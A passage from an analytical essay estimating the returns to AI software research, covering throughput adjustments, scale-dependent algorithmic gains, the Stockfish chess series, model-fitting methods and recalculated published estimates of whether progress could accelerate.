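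Throughput gains can also bias the estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu adjust rental prices for the speed of each chip, but a faster kernel lowers the cost of a useful operation without changing the chip's rated speed. Suppose wages rose by 0.4 log points a year relative to Whitfill and Wu's price of compute, and better code lowered the true price by a further 0.2 a year. Wages then rose by 0.6 a year relative to the true price, and the same behaviour by the firms would imply a σ of 2.58 × 0.4/0.6, or 1.72.

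An experiment would be more informative than another regression on four firms. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. This would test the second version of the model only if some of the budgets were large enough for frontier-scale runs, which only a few companies can afford.

### Faster kernels as an output and an input

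Software research produces faster kernels, which save chip-hours. These kernels are also an input to later research because they let the same chips complete more experiments. Analysts who measure experimental compute in chips or dollars miss this second effect.

Suppose throughput grows by 0.2 log points a year, or 22 percent. Useful experimental compute then grows by 1.5 log points a year instead of 1.3. This raises the growth of effort by 0.67 × 0.2, or 0.13, from 1.15 to about 1.28. As a result, r falls from 0.96 to 0.86.

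The numerator of that estimate counts training operations, so it leaves throughput out. Measured in chip-hours, efficiency would grow by 1.3 log points a year instead of 1.1. There are four possible combinations:

| Efficiency measured in | Throughput left out of effort | Throughput included in effort |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Chip-hours | 1.13 | 1.01 |

Leaving throughput out of both sides gives an estimate of 0.96, and including it in both gives 1.01. Including it on only one side causes larger errors. An analyst who times training runs on fixed hardware but measures research compute in dollars would get 1.13, and one who counts operations in the numerator but adjusts research compute for throughput would get 0.86.

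Eth and Davidson extend the argument to all software gains. They accept that hardware growth may have driven much of the past progress, but reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. The number of experiments could therefore keep growing on a fixed stock of chips.

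To see how much this helps, suppose every gain in efficiency makes experiments cheaper in the same proportion. Both inputs then grow with A during an explosion, so the threshold for r falls from 3 back to 1. But past researchers also benefited from cheaper experiments, so the historical growth of effort has to include them:

0.67 × (1.3 + 1.1) + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.89

This lowers r to 1.1/1.89, or 0.58. Progress would still slow down, because 0.58 is below a threshold of 1, just as 0.96 is below a threshold of 3. The two methods always agree in the Cobb-Douglas case, because including the compute saved on experiments raises 1/r by exactly ε, which cancels the benefit of the lower threshold. These savings therefore help an explosion only as much as they helped past research, and the historical estimate already reflects that help.

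The reply is stronger if σ is below one. In that case, adding researchers alone could raise research effort only up to a limit. But if the compute needed per experiment fell as fast as the number of AI researchers grew, both inputs would grow together and the limit would disappear. An explosion would then require r to be above one, but no longer a negative β. This r would have to be estimated with past reductions in compute per experiment counted as part of historical research effort.

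Higher throughput can ease the computing constraint on research only until the hardware is fully used. At 40 percent utilization, throughput can still rise 2.5-fold, which would raise research effort about 1.8-fold in the Cobb-Douglas form. After that, only learning methods that need fewer operations per experiment could ease the constraint further.

The computing power saved by better algorithms does not help if laboratories use it to train larger models. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms make research runs and frontier training runs more efficient in equal proportion, so the number of frontier-scale experiments stays the same. A laboratory could instead keep the capability of its best model fixed for a time and use the saved computing power to run more experiments, but the results would apply to a model of the current size and might not carry over to larger ones.

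Another of Eth and Davidson's replies is that researchers can run small experiments and extrapolate, which depends on whether the results carry over to larger models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Eth and Davidson also expect abundant AI labour to make experiments more informative by catching bugs before a run starts and stopping runs once the result is clear. Research could also shift towards prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in steps), since neither usually needs much compute.

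There is historical evidence against relying on small experiments. Epoch AI published an account of a literature review and some small tests by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab. The team found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, is easier than discovering a method whose advantage appears only at that scale.

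### Gains that grow with scale

Larger training runs can also raise measured efficiency without any new research. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they save a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs. When developers train bigger models, the savings from these old improvements grow, and the growth appears as software progress in an efficiency series.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations one at a time from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Going back to an older activation function, for example, raised the compute needed to reach the same loss by 17 percent. Four such changes would have raised it 3.43-fold if their effects multiplied, but reversing all four at once raised it only 1.33-fold. Newer components work well partly because they suit each other, so multiplying their separately measured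 effects overstates the total.

They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time. They trained both at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

loss − 1.9 = constant × compute^(−α)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid. In the current version of the paper, α is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer improves faster as compute grows. The LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and about 26 times as much to reach 4.4. The two exponents imply that this ratio grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's training compute. By contrast, the four newer components made little difference to how fast the Transformer improved with scale.

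The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Until 2022, many followed a rule that made large models too big for the amount of text they were trained on. The newer rule, Chinchilla scaling, increases both in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this change reduces the compute needed only slightly at modest scales, but by nearly tenfold for the largest models they considered.

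The first version of the paper, from November 2025, estimated a total gain of 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. The current version lowers this to 3,360-fold, of which the two scale-dependent changes account for about 1,300-fold. In both versions, dividing the total gain by the scale-dependent part leaves a factor of 2.6. Tadepalli derived this factor from the first version and spread it over 11 years, which gives the scale-independent series its growth of 0.09 log points a year.

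### What happens to r when training runs stop growing

Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of modern Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but with the same methods. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year, or 0.49 log points, when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a slightly simpler Transformer. With effort growing by 1.15 log points a year, using the LSTM as the baseline would add 0.42 to r even though the methods had not improved.

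This growth would stop during an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, because training runs could no longer get larger. But excluding scale-dependent improvements altogether would be wrong. If a laboratory had discovered the Transformer while its chips stayed fixed, it would still have gained the full advantage at its current scale and missed only the later growth of that advantage. The rate of 0.09 also excludes the value of the discovery itself, so it is best read as a low extreme.

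Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives a better comparison, using numbers from the first version of the paper. Between 2017 and 2025, the measured efficiency gain was 21,400-fold as training compute grew, but only 155-fold for training runs held at 10^18 operations. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 7 months by the first measure and about every 13 months by the second. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, so progress since then has been much slower at that scale.

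The table divides three growth rates by the effort rate of 1.15, though that rate comes mostly from later years. The last column applies the Cobb-Douglas correction for fixed experimental compute.

| Gains included | Log points per year | r | r after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gains in the current version, 3,360-fold, 2012–2023 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gains at 10^18 operations, 155-fold, 2017–2025 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
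| Scale-independent gains, 2.6-fold, 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

All three estimates are below one even before the correction. The correction does not double-count any effect, because it concerns how many experiments researchers can run, while the growth rates concern how much a discovery saves in the final training run.

### How far the small runs can be trusted

The evidence for scale-dependence comes from very small models. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, and their largest Transformer had about 29 million parameters. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and fewer than 10^17 for the LSTMs, while the conclusions concern runs of up to 10^23. The conclusions therefore depend on the LSTM curve staying straight over a millionfold increase in compute, and nobody has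 trained an LSTM at that scale to check.

A small error in the slope has a large effect over such a wide range of compute. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent up and down while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 operations. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or 0.56 to 0.95 log points a year. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain throughout this range, so that conclusion is less sensitive to the slope than the size of the gain is.

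Poor tuning could make the LSTM look worse than it is. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge.

The remainder of 2.6 does not depend on the LSTM curve, but it does depend on an assumed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models. It is roughly that gain multiplied by the 1.33-fold gain from the four newer components. Forethought cites two other papers that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold from mixture-of-experts models, increasing with scale. If the gain does increase with scale, it belongs with the scale-dependent ones, and the remainder falls to about 1.3.

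Counting gains from better data would raise the remainder. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data, but they cite a study that found most common web datasets differed by up to a factor of three in training efficiency. Adding a threefold gain from data would bring the remainder to 7.8, or 0.19 log points a year. Epoch AI observes that AI capabilities improved in the year before its February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

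It is also unclear whether scale-dependence makes an explosion less likely. Eth and Davidson suggest that researchers may have picked the easiest improvements at each new scale. On fixed chips they would have to keep searching at one scale, where returns could diminish faster than in the historical data. Forethought notes that the opposite could also be true. If each scale has its own set of useful algorithms, a laboratory that automates research with training runs of 10^32 operations might find many that were useless at 10^27. In that case, past progress on smaller models would be weak evidence of how many there are.

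## Fitting the law of motion to data

After obtaining an efficiency series and an effort series, an analyst still has to estimate r from them. Three of the methods Erdil and colleagues compare are relevant here: dividing growth rates, fitting the law of motion to a full time series, and updating a prior on a single growth rate. For the chess program Stockfish, the first two methods produce estimates that differ by a factor of three.

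### Three methods

The ratios so far were calculated by division, a shortcut that assumes balanced growth. Erdil and colleagues show that it also works without that assumption if effort rises steadily and λ is large, because recent effort then far outweighs older effort. If λ is small, older effort still makes up much of the accumulated total, and the ratio can be badly wrong.

The second method, maximum likelihood, uses the whole series. The law of motion implies that between any two dates:

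A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ × (E^λ accumulated between t₁ and t₂)

Real progress is uneven, so the analyst adds a random term to the right side of the equation. A computer then tries many values of λ, β, θ and the size of the random term, and keeps the combination that makes the observed series most probable. Three unknowns require at least four measurements of efficiency, and the random term requires more, so in practice the method needs dozens. Effort must also not simply rise in step with efficiency. If the assumed form of the random term rules out sudden jumps but the data contains one, the estimates of λ and β will be biased.

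The third method is Bayesian and works even with a single average growth rate. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters, and gives more weight to values that would have produced the observed growth. Erdil and colleagues chose a very wide prior for r, with a median of 1 and a 90 percent interval from 0.03 to 37.5. One growth rate per field narrowed it considerably:

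| Field | r by division | Bayesian median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

The medians are not independent support for the ratios, because both use the assumption of balanced growth. The prior also needs a typical speed of progress, and Erdil and colleagues set it to the speed that balanced growth would produce. They caution that this choice has a large effect on the results.

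The separate exponents remain very uncertain. For computer vision, the median λ is 1.41, with an interval from 0.29 to 6.02. A λ of 1.41 means that doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate 2.7-fold, which implies increasing returns to adding researchers. A meta-analysis that Erdil and colleagues cite found fairly strong diminishing returns instead. The intervals also assume that the law of motion fits, which nobody can check with one observation per field.

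### The Stockfish series

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers have improved in public for years. Developers submit each proposed change to Fishtest, which plays the changed program against the current one on volunteers' computers until the result is clear. *Creating my first test*, Stockfish's guide for developers, describes a small simplification that took 38,008 fast games and 91,232 slower ones to pass.

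Erdil and colleagues measure effort by the number of tests that Fishtest completes per day. This measure is closer to a count of experiments than of people, and it depends on computing power as well as ideas. According to the Stockfish project, Fishtest could use tens of thousands of processor cores by the release of Stockfish 16. A test also needs more games when the difference between two versions is small, so the same computers complete fewer tests per day as improvements shrink.

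The efficiency series starts from Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent. The developers regularly measure the rating of new versions in long matches. The Chessprogramming wiki describes matches of 40,000 games each in 2020. Erdil and colleagues convert 255 such measurements into equivalent speed:

A = exp(change in Elo / 142.987)

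With this conversion, a gain of 99 points counts as a doubling of efficiency, because running the old program on a computer twice as fast should raise its rating by about that much.

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network that judges positions in place of handwritten rules. *Useful data*, the developers' page of measurements, reports release tournaments in which version 12 was 174 points stronger than version 11 on one set of openings. Version 11 had gained 32 points over its predecessor. To allow for such jumps, Erdil and colleagues used a random term that allows rare, large upward moves.

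The best fit has a λ of 0.392 and a β of 0.476, which gives an r of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15, about 1.2 standard errors below 1. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence against an explosion, if AI research resembles work on chess programs. It gives this estimate more weight than the evidence from other fields because the chess data is better.

### Why division gives 2.4

Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and tests by 23 percent, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. (If these are ordinary percentages, converting them to log points gives 2.1.) This method is wrong here because growth was far from balanced. At the fitted exponents, growth in effort was raising the growth rate of efficiency by 0.392 × 0.23, or 9 percent a year, while diminishing returns were lowering it by 0.476 × 0.55, or 26 percent a year. Efficiency growth was therefore slowing by about 17 percent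 a year. With effort growing at 0.23 log points a year, the program could sustain efficiency growth of only 0.825 × 0.23, or 0.19 log points a year.

A smoothed version of the series shows the same thing. If efficiency gains 5.5 log points over ten years, following the law of motion exactly at the fitted exponents, it gains 3.7 in the first five years and 1.8 in the second five. Division uses only the total, so it implies that modest growth in effort could sustain the rapid early gains forever.

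Nobody knows how far the series for language models were from balanced growth, so estimates that rely on division could be too high, as they were in chess, or too low.

### What a rating point is worth

The maximum-likelihood estimate of r is inversely proportional to the divisor used to convert Elo to speed. Doubling the divisor halves every logarithm of A, which doubles the fitted β and leaves λ unchanged.

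The value of 142.987 matches a rule in *Useful data* that a 1 percent speed-up adds 1.43 points in long games. The rule applies to speed-ups below about 5 percent, but the efficiency series extends it to gains of several hundredfold. In short games, the same speed-up adds 2.10 points, so an analyst who combined long-game ratings with the short-game rule would get an r of 0.56.

Extra speed also seems to add fewer points for stronger versions. On one set of openings, a 20 percent advantage in thinking time added 38 to 41 points for versions 7 to 11 but only 24.5 for version 15. In a 2023 experiment, developers switched off a shortcut in the neural network's calculations. The program then searched 46 percent fewer positions per second and lost 68 points in long games, which implies a divisor of about 110. Using 110 for the whole series would raise r to 1.07, just above the threshold.

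A single lower divisor would be wrong for the early years, though. If a point represents more speed in recent versions than in old ones, the series understates recent progress, so diminishing returns look too strong and the estimate of r is too low.

Developers can avoid the conversion by giving the older program extra time until the two versions play equally well. *Useful data* reports that version 14 needs about 16 times as long as version 17 in long games. The formula converts their 164-point rating difference on one set of openings to only a 3.1-fold gain. Repeating the equal-strength test for every pair of neighbouring releases would give a much better efficiency series.

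### Faster code and better search

Even a perfect conversion would leave throughput and search improvements in the same series, because both help the program win games. A change from April 2014, reproduced by the testing site Next Chess Move, made the program almost 3 percent faster without changing its search. That speed-up is worth about four points under the formula for long games. A change in how the program chooses which moves to examine could add the same four points without changing its speed. Speed-ups have continued, including one of 5.4 percent in November 2025 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20251113-2113*).

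Stockfish's developers test speed-ups in the same way as other changes, so the effort series also mixes throughput and algorithmic work. Fishtest counts a test of faster code and a test of a new search rule as one test each.

Most of the records needed to separate the two kinds of gain exist. Each change to the program comes with either a new count of positions searched on a standard set of problems or the label "No functional change". An analyst could time the program before and after every change with that label and sum the logarithms of the speed-ups. Subtracting this total from the efficiency series would leave the gains from better search and evaluation. Next Chess Move also publishes the rating and the number of positions searched per second for each development version it tests.

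Positions per second alone cannot separate throughput from algorithmic gains. According to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, versions with the neural network typically search about half as many positions per second as those with the old evaluation, yet play far better. Each position takes more arithmetic, so the lower count does not mean that the processor works less efficiently. Search depth is also misleading. Version 10 examines 338 times as many positions as version 17 to reach a depth of 49, but newer versions reach a given depth partly by skipping more moves, so searches of the same depth can differ in quality.

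The label also differs slightly from the definition of throughput used for AI training. The neural network's shortcut recalculates only the parts of the network that a move affects. It gives the same evaluations with less arithmetic, so developers would label it as no functional change, but measured by operation count, it is an algorithmic gain. Its effect, at 0.62 log points, is too large to ignore. Developers already use a standard Linux tool that counts the instructions and processor cycles in a run, and these counts would help classify such cases.

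### Which way the correction goes

Removing a positive throughput gain from the numerator always lowers r when r is estimated as a ratio of growth rates, but removing throughput gains can raise or lower r when it is fitted to a full series, depending on when the gains happened. The table shows the effect of removing 1.1 log points of hypothetical throughput gains, a fifth of the total, from the smoothed decade. The effort series and λ stay the same, and β is recalculated from the gains that remain in each half.

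| Timing of the throughput gains | Gain left, years 1–5 | Gain left, years 6–10 | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 3.75 | 1.75 | 0.82 |
| All in years 1–5 | 2.65 | 1.75 | 0.97 |
| Spread evenly | 3.20 | 1.20 | 0.53 |
| All in years 6–10 | 3.75 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

If programmers found most of the speed-ups early, removing them from the data makes the remaining progress steadier, so the fit implies weaker diminishing returns. If they found most of them late, removing them reveals a sharp slowdown in search improvements, so the fit implies stronger diminishing returns. Nobody has published the year-by-year split between speed-ups and search improvements for Stockfish, so the estimate of 0.825 could be too high or too low.

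More years of data would not solve this. Four times as many independent measurements would roughly halve the standard error, from 0.15 to about 0.08, but the estimate would still describe the mixture. If the true value for search were 0.53, the longer series would make the wrong answer look more certain. A longer series could also add an error. Once faster code approached the limits of the processor, the mixed series would slow down, and the slowdown would appear in the fit as ideas getting harder to find.

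### American productivity

Erdil and colleagues also applied maximum likelihood to Bloom and colleagues' American productivity data, which cover 66 yearly changes from 1948 to 2014. The best fit has a λ of 1.33 and a β of 5.42, which gives an r of about 0.25. The estimates are imprecise despite the number of observations, with standard errors of 0.82 for λ and 2.51 for β.

Research effort and productivity rose together almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.974, which makes λ and β hard to estimate separately. If both had grown at exactly constant rates, a λ of 1 with a β of 4 would fit as well as a λ of 2 with a β of 8. Only departures from the common trend can distinguish such pairs. By a rule of thumb, the correlation multiplies the information about each exponent by 1 − 0.974², or about 0.05. The 66 observations then provide only about as much information as three would if effort and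 productivity were uncorrelated.

The ratio r is easier to estimate than λ and β separately, provided that effort matters at all. Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data. In six of them λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. The standard error of r is 0.056 without those six and 17.4 with all 100, because β is sometimes close to zero, which makes the ratio enormous.

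The small error of 0.056 therefore depends on assuming that this measure of effort affects productivity, which the data does not establish. A model without this effect fits almost as well (see the section on researcher effort). Someone who is confident on other grounds that research drives productivity can still use the 0.25, but the data adds little support for that belief.

Forecasting the speed of progress requires separate values for λ and β, because acceleration under full automation depends on λ − β. Chan and colleagues use a difference of 0.39, which means efficiency has to double about 8.5 times before progress is ten times as fast. If both exponents were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take 17 doublings.

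### When progress attracts effort

All three methods treat effort as a cause of progress, but people also join fields that are going well. After a breakthrough in a chess program, new developers may join and volunteers may lend more computers. Economists call effort endogenous when it responds to the progress it is supposed to explain.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose that tests have no effect on progress, but that 5 percent more tests follow at once whenever progress is 10 percent faster than expected. Suppose also that the number of tests varies for unrelated reasons about as much as progress varies by luck. A simple regression of progress on tests would then give a λ of 0.4, almost exactly the value fitted for Stockfish. A moderate response from volunteers could therefore produce a result like the Stockfish one, though this example doesn't show that the Stockfish result is spurious.

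The bias can also go the other way. If a laboratory hires more researchers whenever progress stalls, high effort coincides with slow progress and the estimate of λ is too low. More years of data do not remove either bias, because the same response continues in those years.

The usual remedy is an instrument, something that changes effort but affects progress only through effort. For Stockfish, a rise in electricity prices might work if it led volunteers to switch off their computers without changing the quality of developers' ideas. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument but found none that had enough data and plausibly affected progress only through effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests assigning compute budgets at random, which would avoid the problem because a team's budget would not depend on how promising its work looks.

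### Checks before using an estimate

Anyone estimating returns should first compare the fitted model with one in which λ is zero, meaning that effort has no effect. If that were true for Stockfish, a difference in fit at least as large as the observed one would arise only about 0.4 percent of the time.

The next check is to fit both models to the early part of the series and see which better predicts the rest. Erdil and colleagues fitted them to the first 80 percent of the Stockfish data. The model with effort made the remaining 20 percent about 16 times as probable as the model without it, a modest advantage for so many observations. They placed the cut after the 2020 jump because, with the jump in the held-out data, whichever model assigned a higher probability to large jumps would have won. Repeating the comparison with several later cuts would show whether the advantage depends on a few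 months that happened to favor the model with effort.

Comparing plots of the simulated and real series is a much weaker test. The simulated paths for American productivity looked quite similar to the actual data, even though the effect of research effort was not statistically significant.

The comparison with a λ of zero and the held-out data can't detect endogenous effort, because effort and progress remain linked whichever one causes the other. Researchers can look for it by checking whether unusually fast progress in one month predicts more tests in the following months. If it does, they need an instrument for effort or at least a wider error range on the fitted λ.

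Finally, anyone estimating r should refit the model with throughput removed from both series. For Stockfish, this means subtracting the speed-ups from efficiency and leaving out tests of changes that only affect speed. Ambiguous changes, such as the neural network's shortcut, should count as throughput in one fit and as algorithmic gains in another. It is also important to repeat each fit with the directly measured time advantages between releases, because the choice of Elo conversion alone can move r across the threshold.

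## Published estimates recalculated on a common basis

Published estimates of r for AI range from 0.4 to 4. They rely on the same few efficiency series, so most of the spread comes from different measures of effort and from adjustments based on judgement.

### Where the figures come from

Eth and Davidson based their range of 1 to 4 on Erdil and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, along with estimates for other kinds of software. They added their own estimate for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. That gives an r of 4, or 3.6 in log points. This figure is fragile because close to half of the families barely improved. With slightly more of those in the sample, the median, and therefore r, would drop to almost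 zero.

Eth and Davidson then raised their estimate by up to a factor of two to account for improvements that multiply with better training, such as scaffolding and quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits so that it generates tokens faster. They thought gains in capability might justify another factor of two.

In a later paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden start from the same 1.4 and reach a median of 1.2 in five steps.

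| Reason for the step | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, training efficiency in computer vision | | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting add further gains | × 1.45 | about 4 |
| Experimental compute stops growing | about × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scales of hardware to exploit | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

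The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two halving times for image recognition: 9 months from the model fitted to many networks, and 16 months for matching AlexNet's accuracy. Davidson and Houlden prefer the slower rate because it holds the target fixed. But AlexNet's accuracy soon became easy to reach, so the slower rate may reflect an easy target and have little to do with hardware.

For the last step, they assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limits and that r falls linearly to zero as software approaches them. Each order of magnitude of progress therefore lowers r by 0.17, and they expect about three by 2030. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the gain would be about five orders of magnitude, and r would end at 0.85. Faster progress lowers the result in this step, although it raises most estimates of r.

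Davidson and Houlden set the bounds at a third of the median and three times the median, or 0.4 and 3.6, and spread the probability evenly on a log scale. This gives a 58 percent chance that r is above one. As a check, they estimated r for running efficiency alone and got roughly 1 to 2. This estimate includes quantization and better caching, so it counts some throughput gains.

Ho and Whitfill estimated the returns to software research in two ways. Their estimates from paper counts were 1.89 for language models (90 percent interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). Of the three fields they studied, only language models had an interval entirely above one. Their estimate from OpenAI's staff and spending was 0.96.

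Cunningham and colleagues divide ln 3 by ln 3 and get 1. They take threefold annual staff growth from the top of Epoch AI's range of twofold to threefold. For compute, they use growth in the world's stock of AI chips, rounded down from about 3.3-fold a year to threefold. The rounding barely changes the result. If compute grows 3.3-fold and has two thirds of the weight, and staff grows 2.4-fold, effort grows by 1.09 log points, almost exactly ln 3. Tadepalli, who averages prices with operation counts, gets 1.07.

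The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also uses the law of motion in its forecasting model, but without a single parameter r. Research effort in the model depends on the number of experiments and on research taste, the skill of choosing which ones to run. Better taste can sustain an acceleration by itself if:

m > β

Here m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency). The ratio m/β thus has the same threshold as r. Under one set of parameters chosen by project member Eli Lifland, m had a 38 percent chance of exceeding β. Because m is based on judgements about taste rather than on the growth of past effort, it can't be recalculated as the other estimates can.

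METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies this model to fewer parameters and finds that stronger diminishing returns (a higher β) are one of the two changes that most delay the automation of research. METR lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties.

### Four checks

All of these estimates assume balanced growth except the chess figure of 0.825 in Eth and Davidson's evidence. The table compares the estimates on the other three checks.

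| Estimate | r | Throughput in the numerator | Effort series covers the same work | Compute counted as effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | 1–4 | only in the added factor for quantization | no, researchers in other fields | no; range halved later by judgement |
| Forethought | 0.4–3.6 | no | no, authors on computer vision | by judgement |
| Ho and Whitfill, papers on language | 1.89 | no | partly; omits vision and other fields | no |
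| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | 0.96 | no | partly; all staff, no outsiders | yes |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1.00 | no | partly; all staff, no outsiders | yes |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | half | partly; all staff, no outsiders | no |

Most of the numerators exclude throughput, but the staff counts still include the kernel engineers who work on it. This mismatch does not bias the estimates if the number of kernel engineers has grown as fast as the rest of the staff.

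Cunningham and colleagues defend the assumption of balanced growth by pointing to how steady algorithmic progress has been, though they don't expect it to hold if AI starts to speed up research. Ho and Whitfill are less sure about the past, since reasoning models may already have marked an acceleration. The law of motion gives the correction. If the growth rate of efficiency itself rises by a proportion *a* each year, then:

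r = (growth rate of efficiency + a/β) / (growth rate of effort)

### Recalculating r for language models

The recalculation starts with the operation count for 231 language models, which fell by 0.99 log points a year (0.58 to 1.85). It uses staff growth of 0.86 log points a year, with a range from doubling (0.69) to tripling (1.10) each year.

None of the published estimates includes a measured throughput series. The GPT-2 calculations imply that throughput grew by 0.13 to 0.23 log points a year, and serving may have improved faster, so 0.2 is a reasonable central value, with a range of 0.1 to 0.3. For compute, the recalculation uses Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, which are growth of 1.3 and a 67 percent share of research spending.

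Dividing operations by staff gives:

0.99 / 0.86 = 1.15

Adding throughput to the numerator raises this to:

(0.99 + 0.20) / 0.86 = 1.38

That figure applies only while throughput can keep improving. If utilization starts at 40 percent and rises by 0.2 log points a year, it reaches 100 percent in 4.6 years, or sooner if AI speeds up the work. After that, r is 1.15 again.

Counting compute as effort lowers the starting value to:

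0.99 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.86) = 0.99 / 1.155 = 0.86

Faster code also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips, so an analyst who adds throughput at this stage has to add it to both sides:

(0.99 + 0.20) / (0.67 × 1.5 + 0.33 × 0.86) = 1.19 / 1.289 = 0.92

Once throughput stops improving, the 0.20 drops out of the numerator but stays in the denominator, because faster code helped past research. The long-run value is then 0.77.

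On a fixed stock of chips, the Cobb-Douglas correction multiplies the 0.86 by labour's share of 0.33, which gives 0.28.

| Calculation | r | Range | What the range varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations over staff | 1.15 | 0.67–2.15 | growth of efficiency |
| The same, with other staff growth | 1.15 | 0.90–1.43 | staff tripling or doubling each year |
| Throughput added | 1.38 | 1.27–1.50 | growth of throughput |
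| Compute counted | 0.86 | 0.83–0.88 | compute's share of spending |
| Compute counted, throughput on both sides | 0.92 | 0.89–0.95 | growth of throughput |
| Compute counted, chips fixed | 0.28 | 0.21–0.36 | compute's share of spending |

The throughput correction changes r the least. It raises r by 20 percent when effort counts only staff and by 8 percent when effort also includes compute. Uncertainty about staff growth moves r by a little more than 20 percent in either direction. Counting compute lowers r by 26 percent, and also holding the stock of chips fixed brings the total reduction to 75 percent.

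Handling throughput inconsistently can still change whether an estimate falls above or below one. Adding it to the numerator but not to experimental compute gives 1.19/1.155, or 1.03, which suggests accelerating progress, while the consistent figure is 0.92. Throughput would have to grow by 0.5 log points, or 65 percent, a year to raise the consistent figure to one. Starting from 40 percent utilization, that growth could last less than two years.

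The assumption of balanced growth is about as important. With β at 0.5, the estimate of 0.86 would rise to one if efficiency growth had increased by just over 8 percent a year, for example from 0.99 to 1.07. The interval of 0.58 to 1.85 is far too wide to show whether this happened.

### The published estimates side by side

The next table applies the same corrections to each published estimate, keeping the original figures for efficiency and people. The estimates from Eth and Davidson and from Forethought share the first row because both began with computer vision. Every row uses OpenAI's compute growth and spending share except the one for Cunningham and colleagues, whose effort series already includes compute.

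| Estimate | People only | Compute counted | Throughput on both sides | Compute counted, chips fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, authors | 1.44 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Ho and Whitfill, papers on language | 1.89 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | 1.29 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.32 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.26 |

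Counting compute lowers the range of estimates from 1.00–1.89 to 0.80–1.00. Some of this narrowing is automatic, because compute has two thirds of the weight and grows at the same rate in most rows. Using OpenAI's rate is also questionable for the first two rows, which mostly describe universities and earlier years. If experimental compute in those fields grew only 2.5-fold a year, counting it would give estimates of 1.11 for computer vision and 1.31 for language papers.

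In the column with throughput on both sides, three estimates are between 1.01 and 1.05. Including throughput moves two of them across the threshold, from 0.96 and 0.99. But these changes are about 0.05, much smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs. Tadepalli's estimate hardly changes because half of the throughput gain was already in its numerator.

With the stock of chips fixed, no estimate exceeds about a third, and throughput makes little difference. The language-model recalculation, multiplied by labour's share, is 0.30 while throughput is still improving and 0.25 after it stops improving.

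### Why Forethought's median is higher

Forethought's median estimate of 1.2 also assumes fixed chips, but it is about four times the recalculated 0.28. Units account for a factor of two, because Davidson and Houlden count a doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of research labour. In those units, the 0.28 becomes 0.57.

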